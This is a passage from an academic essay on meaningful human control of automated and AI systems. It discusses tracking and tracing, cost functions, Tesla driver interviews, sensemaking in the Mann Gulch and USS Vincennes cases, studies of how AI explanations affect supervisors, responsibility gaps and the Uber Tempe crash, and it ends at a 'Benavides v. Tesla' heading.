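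Many researchers had described tracking as responding to people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that the theory's origins rule this out. An addict and a person under hypnosis both act on motivating reasons, but they lack control because they cannot respond to normative reasons, so tracking must also concern normative reasons. The example of the drug dealer's attack dog supports this argument. The dog tracks the dealer's motivating reasons very well, but only the normative reading treats the harm to the victim as a reason against attacking whether or not the dealer cares about it.

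The normative reading creates a practical problem. A designer can ask drivers what they want, but somebody has to judge what they ought to want, and that will often be the designer. A car that prevents a driver with a badly injured passenger from exceeding the speed limit might be tracking an engineer's idea of good reasons rather than the good reasons themselves.

Veluwenkamp also identifies a problem with using tracking to decide who is responsible. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that every moral reason is a reason for everybody. If a cyclist's safety is equally a reason for the driver, the engineer and the mayor, then the car's response to the cyclist does not show which of them is in control. Veluwenkamp considers denying that moral reasons are shared in this way, returning to motivating reasons, or letting the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible.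 He prefers the last option.

Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come with a person's roles. The research leader must keep unpublished work confidential because she belongs to a particular institution, so an agent that respects this duty is tracking her reasons. Their reply works best when only one person has the relevant role. In traffic, a driver, an engineer and the manager of a taxi fleet may each have a professional or legal duty not to endanger cyclists, so a car that gives way to a cyclist is tracking a reason all three have. Relying on tracing to determine who must answer for the system avoids this problem, because tracking then concerns only what the system responds to.

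### Can control be meaningful without being effective?

Control can be effective, meaningful, both or neither. Four farmers who each use a drone to spray a field beside a public footpath can illustrate these cases.

Anna's drone covers the field evenly and stops spraying when somebody walks by. She has trained with it and leaves it in the shed on foggy days because she knows it cannot detect people in fog. Her control is both effective and meaningful. Ben's drone covers the field just as well but keeps spraying when somebody walks by, and Ben doesn't know this. His control is effective but not meaningful. Carl's control is neither effective nor meaningful, because his drone drifts in the wind, misses half the weeds and sprays the path, and neither he nor the manufacturer knows how much wind it can handle.

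Dora understands her drone as well as Anna does, and it always stops for walkers. But the path is popular, so the drone keeps stopping and Dora never gets the field sprayed. The drone still responds to the relevant moral reasons, and she can answer for what it does. Dora therefore seems to have meaningful control without effectiveness, although Flemisch and colleagues treat effectiveness as a prerequisite for meaningful control.

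The two views are compatible because they concern different results. Dora's control is ineffective for spraying but effective for sparing the walkers. If the drone stopped for only half of them, it would no longer meet the tracking condition. Meaningful control therefore requires effectiveness in whatever matters morally, but not in the user's other aims. Sometimes the user's aim is also what matters morally. For example, an ambulance that rarely reaches its patients cannot be under meaningful control, because the need to reach them is itself a moral reason.

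This also shows that the theory must be stricter for machines than for people. Under Fischer and Ravizza's account, a person can be responsible if the mechanism behind their action leads them to act on good reasons in *some* circumstances. Nobody would accept a car that braked for pedestrians only some of the time. Baum and colleagues' requirement that behaviour vary "systematically" with the reasons is better, but an engineer still can't tell from it how many failures are too many.

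### Moral reasons in the cost function

Control engineers object, with good reason, that moral reasons can simply enter the cost function. By the counterfactual test, a robot arm with a camera and the right cost term tracks at least one moral reason, the presence of a bystander. The dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* translates human reasons into machine-readable form. It adds a layer that evaluates the car's possible paths alongside the existing planner, without requiring new controllers. Engineers can also represent an absolute prohibition, such as never entering an occupied crossing, as a constraint on the cost minimisation.

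Somebody still has to set the weights. Suppose a car is behind a cyclist on a narrow road, and overtaking now would save 20 seconds but add a one-in-a-million chance of injuring the cyclist. Let the cost be

J = w₁ × (seconds lost) + w₂ × (probability of injury)

Overtaking scores better whenever w₂ is less than 20 million times w₁. Twenty million seconds is about 230 days, so whoever sets the weights is deciding whether an injury to a cyclist is worse than 230 days of delay for drivers. Such a trade-off is not objectionable in itself, and governments make similar ones when they decide which roads to improve. But the manufacturer may choose the weights without consulting cyclists or drivers.

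Unforeseen reasons are a separate problem. Baum and colleagues adopt, as a working assumption, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's view that a feature can count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another. The AI secretary may by default decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but it should not decline one from a journalist who is also a long-standing collaborator. In a simple weighted sum, each feature always counts in the same direction, so an engineer who wants exceptions must add terms for combinations of features. Thirty yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations, and the engineer may still have left out a feature that matters.

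Engineers need not write all these terms by hand. They can train a model on human judgements or instruct it in ordinary language, and it may then respond sensibly to a reason that nobody foresaw. This is a strong reply for tracking, but it can make tracing harder. Nobody chose the model's individual weights, and the person who vouches for it may not know what it will treat as a reason next time. Baum and colleagues accept that no list of reasons will be complete, so their research leader has to keep revising hers.

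The cost function also cannot determine who is responsible for it. Veluwenkamp imagines a definition on which a weapon system is under meaningful control if and only if it always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. Even if this were the right aim, the definition would not identify who was responsible when the system killed somebody unjustly. An engineer could add a penalty for operating without a qualified supervisor, but if the penalty for delay were large enough, the system would operate without one anyway. A strict constraint would prevent this, but the machine can check only for signs of a qualified supervisor, such as a login or a certificate, while tracing requires a person who really understands the system. Somebody must also be able to defend the weights to the cyclist, and adding another term to the cost function cannot ensure that.

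The objection therefore works fairly well against tracking but much less well against tracing. It also uses the word "efficient" too broadly. An engineer who adds the cyclist's safety, an absolute prohibition and a qualified supervisor has met many of the extra demands of meaningful control, and they are still extra demands even if the result is called efficient.

### A wider meaning of "effective"

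Someone could instead define "effective" broadly enough to cover everything "meaningful" was supposed to add. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat the two words as synonyms. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person needs four things to achieve it. One is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, which a broken stop button does not provide. Another is epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what would reduce the risk. A third is self-control, which they understand as guidance control, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through. A person can lose it when tired or drunk, or when the job is so dull that a normal person's mind will wander.

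The remaining condition is fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He can have causal power, epistemic access and self-control and still make the outcome worse. In their view, those three conditions make a person morally responsible, so effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

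On this definition, unlike that of Flemisch and colleagues, the drug dealer does not control his dog effectively. He has power over it, knows what it will do and can restrain himself, but his intentions are bad. Both groups can agree on every fact about the dealer and on what is wrong with him, so this part of the dispute is only about words.

The two theories differ in more than terminology, because they require designers to build different things. Both require a working stop button, information that people can understand, and a job that a person can do attentively. But the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues describe the person who oversees the system, whereas the tracking condition applies to the system as a whole. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of an automated car half a second before impact. Even an excellent supervisor has no causal power in that time, so her oversight is ineffective.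 The tracking condition also requires the car to respond to the pedestrian without her.

Sterz and colleagues also deliberately leave "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because different situations call for different amounts of knowledge and power. That is reasonable, but the problem of which reasons count remains, now as the problem of which intentions are fitting. Whether meaningful control requires more than effectiveness therefore depends largely on how much the definition of "effective" already includes.

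### The Tesla interviews

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, applied tracking and tracing to a product in everyday use. They analysed 99 of 103 interviews with people who drove with Tesla's Autopilot and the test version of its Full Self-Driving software, FSD Beta, leaving out four interviews in German. Both systems steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The interviewers recruited drivers mainly through Tesla groups on social media and talked to them on Zoom for an average of 78 minutes. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) had already used the same interviews to study tracking.

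To assess tracking, the researchers searched the transcripts for passages about emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping. They checked whether each feature had worked as Tesla describes it, and whether the driver spoke of it with trust or a feeling of safety. Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring did well on both counts in more than 80% of the passages about them. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. One driver said emergency braking had prevented a crash with someone the driver had not seen. Another had to take over at highway speed to avoid hitting a piece of wood, and several complained of "phantom braking" for obstacles that did not exist. Sometimes a feature worked as designed and still alarmed the driver. One car braked hard for a vehicle turning about 200 metres ahead, and its driver worried about being hit from behind.

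For tracing, Suryana and colleagues compared the drivers' accounts with Tesla's instructions to keep their hands on the wheel, stay alert, be ready to correct the car and remain responsible for it. Thirty-nine drivers mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel, and 13 mentioned one hand. Nineteen said they had to maintain control and responsibility, including one who expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot. Yet many were less alert and less ready to intervene with Autopilot, which they trusted on highways, than with FSD Beta, which they considered riskier. The researchers conclude that neither system fully satisfies the requirements of meaningful human control.

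Drivers may not behave as they say they do in interviews, but a small observational study is consistent with their accounts. Gershon, Haus and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people new to partial automation during a month with Autopilot. The drivers learned the sequence of the car's attention reminders and found periods when they could do other things.

Suryana and colleagues acknowledge many limits. The participants were Tesla users in the United States and Canada recruited online, and Tesla had chosen the FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores. The study considers only safety reasons and the expectations of drivers and the manufacturer, so it leaves out what pedestrians and cyclists expect when it assesses whether the car tracks the relevant reasons. A 2023 paper was already based on the same interviews, and the software has changed since.

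The measures fit the theory only loosely. A driver can feel safe in a car that would not behave differently if a moral reason were different, and feeling safe is closer to the motivating reasons that Veluwenkamp warns against tracking. For tracing, the researchers examined only drivers, because Tesla assigns responsibility to them. A Tesla engineer with the proper understanding might meet the condition, but interviews with drivers could not reveal this. The study therefore gives good evidence that drivers are unreliable supervisors, but weaker evidence about whether anyone else could fill the role.

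The measures of tracking and tracing can also conflict. One driver trusted the software to stay in the lane and so paid less attention to the car's position. Suryana and colleagues count this as a success for tracking, but the same trust may leave the driver less prepared to take over. Others said they used the freed attention to watch the traffic further ahead, which would make them better supervisors. The interviews cannot show which effect is larger. If a designer's cost function contained only lane error and driver effort, both kinds of driver would count as an improvement.

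## What must the people in control be able to make sense of?

The Tesla drivers who watched the traffic further ahead could benefit only if they understood what they saw. People in control of a system face three tasks of this kind, and a display may help with one but not the others. Signal detection means telling whether something is there. Situation awareness means knowing what is going on and what will happen next, and sensemaking means working out what kind of situation this is.

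### Detecting signals and being aware of a situation

A naval officer watching for hostile aircraft can be right in two ways, by shooting at a hostile aircraft (a hit) or by leaving a harmless one alone (a correct rejection). The officer can also miss a hostile aircraft or shoot at a harmless one, which is a false alarm. The evidence is rarely conclusive, so the officer needs a threshold. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the aircraft is hostile, and let C_M and C_F be the costs of a miss and a false alarm. If correct choices cost nothing, shooting has the lower expected cost when

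p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F

which is the same as p > C_F/(C_F + C_M). If shooting down a harmless aircraft is three times as bad as missing a hostile one, the officer should hold fire unless p is above 75%. Moral weights fit into this formula as easily as they fit into the cost functions of control theory.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also treats monitoring AI systems as signal detection. An overseer can fail because the relevant cue is unavailable, or because they don't notice it or misinterpret it.

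Situation awareness covers more than single signals. The American engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending them, and projecting what comes next. The officer might perceive an aircraft 20 nautical miles away at 400 knots, comprehend that it is an airliner on its usual route, and project that it will be overhead in three minutes. Researchers often test situation awareness by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking participants what was happening. Flemisch and colleagues list good situation awareness as a requirement of both effective and meaningful control, so it can't distinguish the two.

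Both ideas work best when people know the relevant categories beforehand. The threshold formula assumes that every aircraft is either hostile or harmless, and whoever writes the questions to ask when a simulation is paused must already know which facts matter. Endsley's second level includes some interpretation, so it partly overlaps with sensemaking. But people need sensemaking most when they don't yet know which questions to ask.

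### Weick's account and the Mann Gulch fire

The best-known theory of sensemaking comes from the American organisational psychologist Karl Weick. In *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking*, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (2005) describe sensemaking as turning circumstances into a situation that people comprehend in words and can use as "a springboard into action".

In Weick's account, people interpret events according to who they think they are, and they often understand their actions only in retrospect. They notice a few cues out of far more than they could attend to, and build a story around them. They test the story against what others say and do until it is plausible enough to act on, which may be well before it is accurate. Their actions also change the situation they are trying to interpret, which Weick calls enactment. This account provides no test like the rank test for observability.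 *Making sense of the sensemaking perspective* quotes Weick as describing his perspective as a set of heuristics rather than an algorithm.

*The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) applied these ideas to a forest fire. On 5 August 1949, fifteen smokejumpers (firefighters who arrive by parachute) landed at Mann Gulch in Montana and met a ranger who had been fighting the fire alone. They expected a "10:00 fire", one they could surround by ten the next morning. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, stopped for a quick meal while his deputy led the crew towards the river, and one man took photographs. Weick thinks such cues persuaded the others that the fire could not be serious, even though it looked intense.

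Dodge had just rejoined the crew when he saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead. He turned the men round and led them up a steep slope, but flames 30 feet high were gaining on them at 610 feet a minute. He told them to drop their tools. Then he lit a second fire in the grass in front of them and ordered them to lie down in its ashes, where the main fire would have nothing to burn. Nobody obeyed. Dodge survived in the ashes, two men escaped through a crevice in the ridge, and the other thirteen died.

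According to Weick, the crew lost its organisation and its understanding of what was happening at the same time. Smoke, noise and distance stopped the men from comparing impressions. Once they had thrown away their tools, they were no longer clearly firefighters with a foreman, so an order that could have saved them sounded mad. He concludes that they did not have a decision problem in the usual sense, because people who don't know what is happening have nothing definite to decide.

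Weick relied on a book by Norman Maclean, who began collecting documents 27 years after the fire. By then Dodge had died, and any account of what the thirteen dead men thought is largely inference. A simpler explanation, which may be true alongside Weick's, is that the crew did not know about escape fires. Firefighters have since learned to light them, and that grass fires behave differently from some timber fires. If so, the men lacked a category that would have made sense of the order, and better training might have saved them even if the crew had still stopped working as a team.

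### How people question and replace a frame

Weick writes more about how a group loses its understanding than about how one person revises theirs. The data/frame model, which the psychologist Gary Klein introduced with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman in 2006, addresses how individuals do this. Data are signals of events, and a frame is a structure that explains them, such as a story, a map or a diagnosis. Klein's *Data-Frame Theory* describes sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. Data and frames depend on each other, because a frame also guides the search for more data.

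In the earlier example, a research leader's AI secretary declined her students' meeting requests. At the end of the week her calendar is pleasantly empty and the refusals are polite, so she adopts the frame "it is protecting my time". This frame leads her to count the hours saved. She elaborates it when she notices that the secretary is particularly strict about requests made at short notice.

Then one of her students complains. She can preserve the frame by explaining the complaint away, perhaps because the student asked too late, or question the frame by checking what it would lead her to expect. If the agent is protecting her time for important work, it should mainly refuse unimportant meetings, but she finds that most of its refusals went to students. She now compares the old frame with a rival, "it is cutting off my students", and looks for data that would tell them apart. If the rival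 fits better, she adopts it and sees the strict rule about notice as the cause of the problem rather than a strength.

Keeping a frame is often right, since many anomalies are noise. A supervisor who abandoned her frame after every complaint would overcorrect, like the pilot whose gain is too high for the delay. The danger is that she can have a reasonable explanation for each anomaly even when her frame is wrong.

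### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The ship was in a gunfight with Iranian boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both military and civilian aircraft. The ship's data tapes show that the plane climbed steadily inside its air corridor and transmitted a civilian identification code throughout.

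The crew's frame began with a misleading military code, which appeared briefly on an identification console and which they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had selected the airliner on his console when it was near Bandar Abbas, and the console kept accepting replies from that area as the plane flew on. He announced an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the control room disputed the identification.

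Other data then seemed to fit. The pilot did not answer radio warnings, probably because he was busy with the climb and not listening to the distress frequency. The plane was three or four miles from the centre of a corridor 20 miles wide. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend. When the plane was about 15 nautical miles away, an operator began to report that it was descending, though his own screen would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed this on without checking the screen in front of him. The captain, Will Rogers, was occupied with the boats and a jammed gun. He fired less than four minutes after learning of the aircraft, and the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet.

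Altitude was observable in the engineer's sense, and the inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the combat system's data alone. But the system's design was also partly at fault. The console made it easy to attach one aircraft's code to another aircraft, and the large screens the commanders shared could not show altitude in real time.

Investigators disagreed about why the operator reported a descent. Medical officers, who arrived after the formal hearing had closed, suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person unconsciously distorts data to fit an expected story. This closely resembles preserving a frame. The inquiry also considered simpler explanations: the operator had read out the decreasing distance to the plane and others took it for altitude, or he had confused the two numbers himself. Senior officers also disagreed about how much the error mattered.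 General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote that the final report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the plane was still approaching, unidentified and silent.

They might also have asked how the ship got into the fight. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible, for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), an account from an American diplomatic history association, says the cruiser was pursuing the boats in Iranian territorial waters. If so, the crew had helped create the situation in which an approaching aircraft looked like an attacker, which Weick calls enactment.

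The crew of another American ship, USS Sides, was tracking the same plane and judged it non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. The data could evidently be read differently, although the Sides was some 18 miles away and did not have a plane heading straight for it during a gunfight.

### Is shared meaning enough?

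Flemisch and colleagues cite Weick's suggestion that organisations should turn from decision making towards shared meaning. They infer that the "meaningful" in meaningful human control refers partly to individual meaning but "even more" to meaning that an organisation shares, and they extend this to societies, with their laws and moral norms. This emphasis on shared meaning has practical appeal because, in their model, operators, commanders and governments all influence the same system, and they can hardly coordinate if each has a different idea of what is going on.

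But "meaning" is now being used in a different sense. A situation has meaning for people who can make sense of it, whereas Article 36 wanted control to be substantial enough to matter morally. Shared meaning did not protect the passengers in the Vincennes case. The captain, his adviser and the key operators all sincerely believed that they were engaging a hostile aircraft, and their account spread beyond the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first described the plane as diving and outside its normal corridor. Nor is shared meaning always necessary. Anna, the farmer who knows when her spraying drone cannot detect walkers, can control it meaningfully without an organisation.

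Flemisch and colleagues have a partial answer. They also require control to have a positive meaning for the stakeholders, including the passengers, so the Vincennes case does not count as meaningful control. But this is a moral requirement, and Weick's theory does not supply it, since a story can be plausible enough to act on and still leave out the people who matter most.

Sensemaking and meaningful control are connected in a weaker sense, because people can respond to a moral reason only if they recognize that it might apply to their situation. To make a better decision, Rogers needed to take seriously that the aircraft might be full of passengers. He did not need better values, since protecting his crew from an attacking fighter would have been a good reason to fire.

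A captain who cared only about defending his ship would also want to tell fighters from airliners, so the case does not distinguish meaningful from effective control very well. Their requirements differ when a mistake harms people who are irrelevant to the controller's aim. For example, a farmer who cares only about spraying evenly does not need a display that helps him realise that the field next door is hosting a school sports day.

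### Do explanations help people understand a case?

Many AI systems now give their supervisors an explanation with each output. Ideally, the explanation helps them understand the case, but it might only make them more confident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations increased people's confidence in AI answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

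 *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) adds that explanations can improve people's judgement when they reveal where the model's reasoning differs from their own.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They asked 27 people to find the missing panel in visual puzzles. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer each time. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61. The explanation then raised confidence to 3.81 but did not improve accuracy, which was 48.8%.

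An experiment with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, found the opposite. Cohen and colleagues divided 80 people into four groups and chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw an explanation written by a language model got 72.5%. They corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% in the answer-only group, and no group corrected as many as half. One likely reason for the opposite result is that a verbal argument is easier to check step by step than a verbal account of a visual pattern. But the two experiments also used different AI models, so the type of task may not explain the whole difference.

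The content of an explanation also matters. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested five groups of 25 people on science and mathematics problems too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong. Some saw only the answer, and others also saw the model's reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

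Judging from the published figures, people accepted about 53% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 58% when they saw an argument in favour, and 47% when they saw arguments on both sides. The argument in favour also raised acceptance of correct answers from 61% to 75%. Overall accuracy was 53.8% without an explanation and 60.4% with arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but showing the model's full reasoning gave the same overall accuracy. With about 100 wrong answers per group, differences of five or six points could easily be due to chance.

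Explanations do not always raise confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that average confidence among roughly 200 participants was between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 whether or not they saw an explanation. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users of a scheduling tool for nurses liked the explanations and looked at them, but the explanations did not lead them to accept more advice or feel surer of their decisions. A supervisor who says an explanation was helpful may therefore have made the same decision they would have made without it.

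*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a way to reconcile such results. It re-analyses two older experiments and finds that explanations helped people detect deceptive texts but hardly helped them classify a text's sentiment. In the sentiment task, the explanations contained little useful information that people did not already have. This suggests that designers should find out what information supervisors lack before deciding what to explain.

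The questions in the puzzle, logic and science experiments had known correct answers, and participants knew what kind of question they faced. These experiments tested whether people could detect a wrong answer, which is closer to signal detection than to sensemaking. None tested whether a supervisor would notice that the AI had correctly answered the wrong question. Presenting arguments on both sides comes closest to helping a supervisor notice this, because it offers another explanation to someone who may not have thought of one, although one officer on the Vincennes offered another explanation and it made no difference.

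## When is it fair to hold a person accountable for what a system does?

An officer on the Vincennes suggested that the approaching aircraft might be commercial. He understood the situation better than his captain did, but the captain decided whether to fire. Few people would blame the officer for the deaths, and most would hold the captain at least partly accountable. Automated systems make such judgements harder, because the person closest to the harm may have understood little of the situation and made almost none of the decisions.

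### What "responsible" can mean

Causal responsibility means only that something contributed to an outcome. The console that attached a military code to the airliner was causally responsible, in part, for the airliner's destruction. Moral responsibility means that a person deserves blame or praise. *Meaningful human command* (2023), a paper on autonomous weapons, gives the usual conditions for moral responsibility: the person makes their own decisions, knows the circumstances, and can act as they intend to. A console meets none of these conditions, so it is not morally responsible.

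Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. Courts can impose it on someone who is not morally at fault. Under strict liability, for example, a manufacturer may have to pay for an injury from a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

Accountability is a relation between two parties. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in describing an actor who must answer to a forum, which can question the actor, judge the conduct, and require a correction or some other consequence. The forum might be a court, a parliament or an employer. A log of what a system did is useful evidence for a forum, but keeping a log does not by itself hold anyone accountable.

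It can be fair to demand an explanation from someone whom it would be unfair to punish. A hospital director, for example, may have to explain a death to a public inquiry even though nobody was to blame for it. He owes the explanation because of his job and because he can find out what happened. Punishing him would require showing that he could have prevented the death and should have. A person can also be to blame without having to explain anything, as when an engineer hides a defect and nobody ever questions her.

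### The responsibility gap argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is morally responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict what it will do.
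3. For some of its behaviour, therefore, neither of them has the control that responsibility requires.
4. The machine cannot bear the responsibility itself.
5. So there are some harms for which nobody can fairly bear responsibility.

Many current AI models do not learn while in use. That hardly weakens the second premise, because their developers cannot fully predict them either.

In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons that choose their own targets. He considers three candidates for blame when such a weapon kills the wrong people. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could make mistakes, and they did not choose the target. The commander ordered the mission but did not determine whom the weapon would attack. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be pointless. Sparrow also holds that fighting a just war requires someone who can answer for the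 deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

Both versions depend on what "well enough" means in the first premise. If it means predicting each act, the premise is false, because a man who leaves an untrained dog alone with a toddler cannot predict the bite but knows enough to be blamed for it. If it means knowing what kinds of harm are likely, the premise is plausible, but the third step no longer follows, because manufacturers and operators often know this much. This leaves a smaller gap, for harms of a kind that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

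### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the term "responsibility gap" covers four problems, which they call gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. For example, a hospital might use software to rank the patients waiting in its emergency department, and a woman with sepsis might die after waiting for hours near the bottom of the list.

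There is a culpability gap if nobody deserves blame for the patient's death, perhaps because the engineers tested the software properly and the nurse had good grounds to rely on it. There is a gap in moral accountability if the nurse and the doctors cannot tell the family why she ranked so low because they don't know themselves. There is a gap in public accountability if officials, such as the hospital's board, cannot explain the ranking to an inquiry because the supplier keeps its method secret.

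There is a gap in active responsibility, even before anyone dies, if the engineers and managers who should be checking whether the software misses sepsis do not see this as their job or have no means of doing it.

A designer who solves one of these problems may leave the others unsolved. A screen that shows the reasons for each patient's rank would help the nurse explain the rank to the family, but it would not make anyone culpable. Of the four gaps, the one in active responsibility is probably the most useful for a designer to know about, because closing it may prevent the death.

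### Matching accountability to control

Flemisch and colleagues connect six concepts in a diagram: ability, authority, autonomy, responsibility, control and accountability. Authority is permission to act. In their account, people who lack ability, authority or autonomy do not have meaningful control, so they should not be held accountable. They also treat responsibility as partly a feeling, because a person who feels responsible for a system will try harder to control it.

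In practice, the links mean that a person's authority should not exceed their ability, and that they should not be held accountable for more than they can control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues come close to the second rule when they write that a person's responsibility should be "commensurate with" their ability and authority to control the system.

The hospital can break these links in several ways. If the nurse is allowed to change the ranking but has never learned what the software takes into account, her authority exceeds her ability, and she may move the loudest patient ahead of the sickest. If she recognises the sepsis but only a manager can change the list, she lacks the authority to use her skill. Even with both ability and authority, she lacks autonomy if the hospital gives her ten seconds per patient and reprimands nurses who often overrule the software.

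If the hospital dismisses her after the death in any of these cases, her accountability exceeds her control. But the manager who set the ten-second limit may never have to explain it. The rules should therefore also require the converse of the second rule, that accountability not fall short of control. Otherwise, a hospital could comply by holding nobody accountable.

The word "exceed" also suggests that control and accountability can be measured on one scale. Nobody can do this precisely, although some engineers have proposed an entropy-based measure of a person's share in an outcome. The timing of the measurement also matters, because the drunk driver from the discussion of guidance control gave up his control himself, whereas the nurse did not choose to have only ten seconds.

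Large organisations can break the second link without any AI. In *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, Umbrello (2021) uses a case from the researcher Merel Ekelhof in which a pilot bombs a military compound on a night of heavy cloud and rain. Other people have chosen the target, estimated the harm to civilians and checked the law. The pilot flies to the release area, an onboard computer suggests when to drop the bombs, and satellite navigation guides them down. The pilot cannot see the target or judge the results afterwards.

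Umbrello concludes that the pilot's control is not meaningful, and that we should ask instead whether the military as an organisation has meaningful control. This is a good reason not to put all the blame on the pilot if the bombs hit a school. But an inquiry should also examine individuals within the organisation. Somebody estimated the harm to civilians, and unless the inquiry can find out who did so and on what evidence, spreading control over many people may leave each of them accountable for too little.

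### Moral crumple zones

The dismissed nurse is in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The term comes from cars, where a crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. As Elish described it in 2019, blaming the operator protects the technological system and, often, the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that accounts which stop at pilot error leave out how automation had reduced their practice and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

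Militaries like to distinguish soldiers who are good apples from bad apples, who do wrong knowingly, and mad apples, who do not know what they are doing. *Meaningful human command* suggests a further category, the "cooked" apple, a sane and rational soldier who becomes the moral crumple zone in a complex information environment.

The concept is easy to overuse, since an operator's lawyer will blame the system even when the operator was careless. The term applies only when the operator had little control and received a great deal of blame. Two fatal car crashes show how hard it can be to tell whether both conditions are met.

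### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to supervise the system. Flemisch and colleagues call it the first crash in which a highly automated vehicle killed a pedestrian, and describe complacency and controllability as central to the investigation.

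The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone during much of the trip. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as part of the probable cause, and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The software also failed. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and could not predict her path correctly. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system calculated that it was about to hit her. It then suppressed its response for one second, a delay Uber had built in to prevent needless emergency braking, and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking when its own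 system was in use.

Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one some months earlier, and it seldom checked the recordings that could have shown operators using their phones. The NTSB's list of contributing causes included the company's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber as a company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

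Was Vasquez in a moral crumple zone? In the last 0.2 seconds she had no control, because nobody can react that fast. Earlier in the trip she had some, because she could have put the phone away and watched the road, so it was fair to hold her accountable for not watching. But Uber had given one person a dull task that people are known to do badly, removed the colleague who might have noticed, and switched off a backup. It had far more control than she did over whether an operator's lapse would kill somebody, and it faced no criminal trial. The unfairness lies mainly in how differently she and Uber were treated, and less in what happened to her.

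### Benavides v. Tesla

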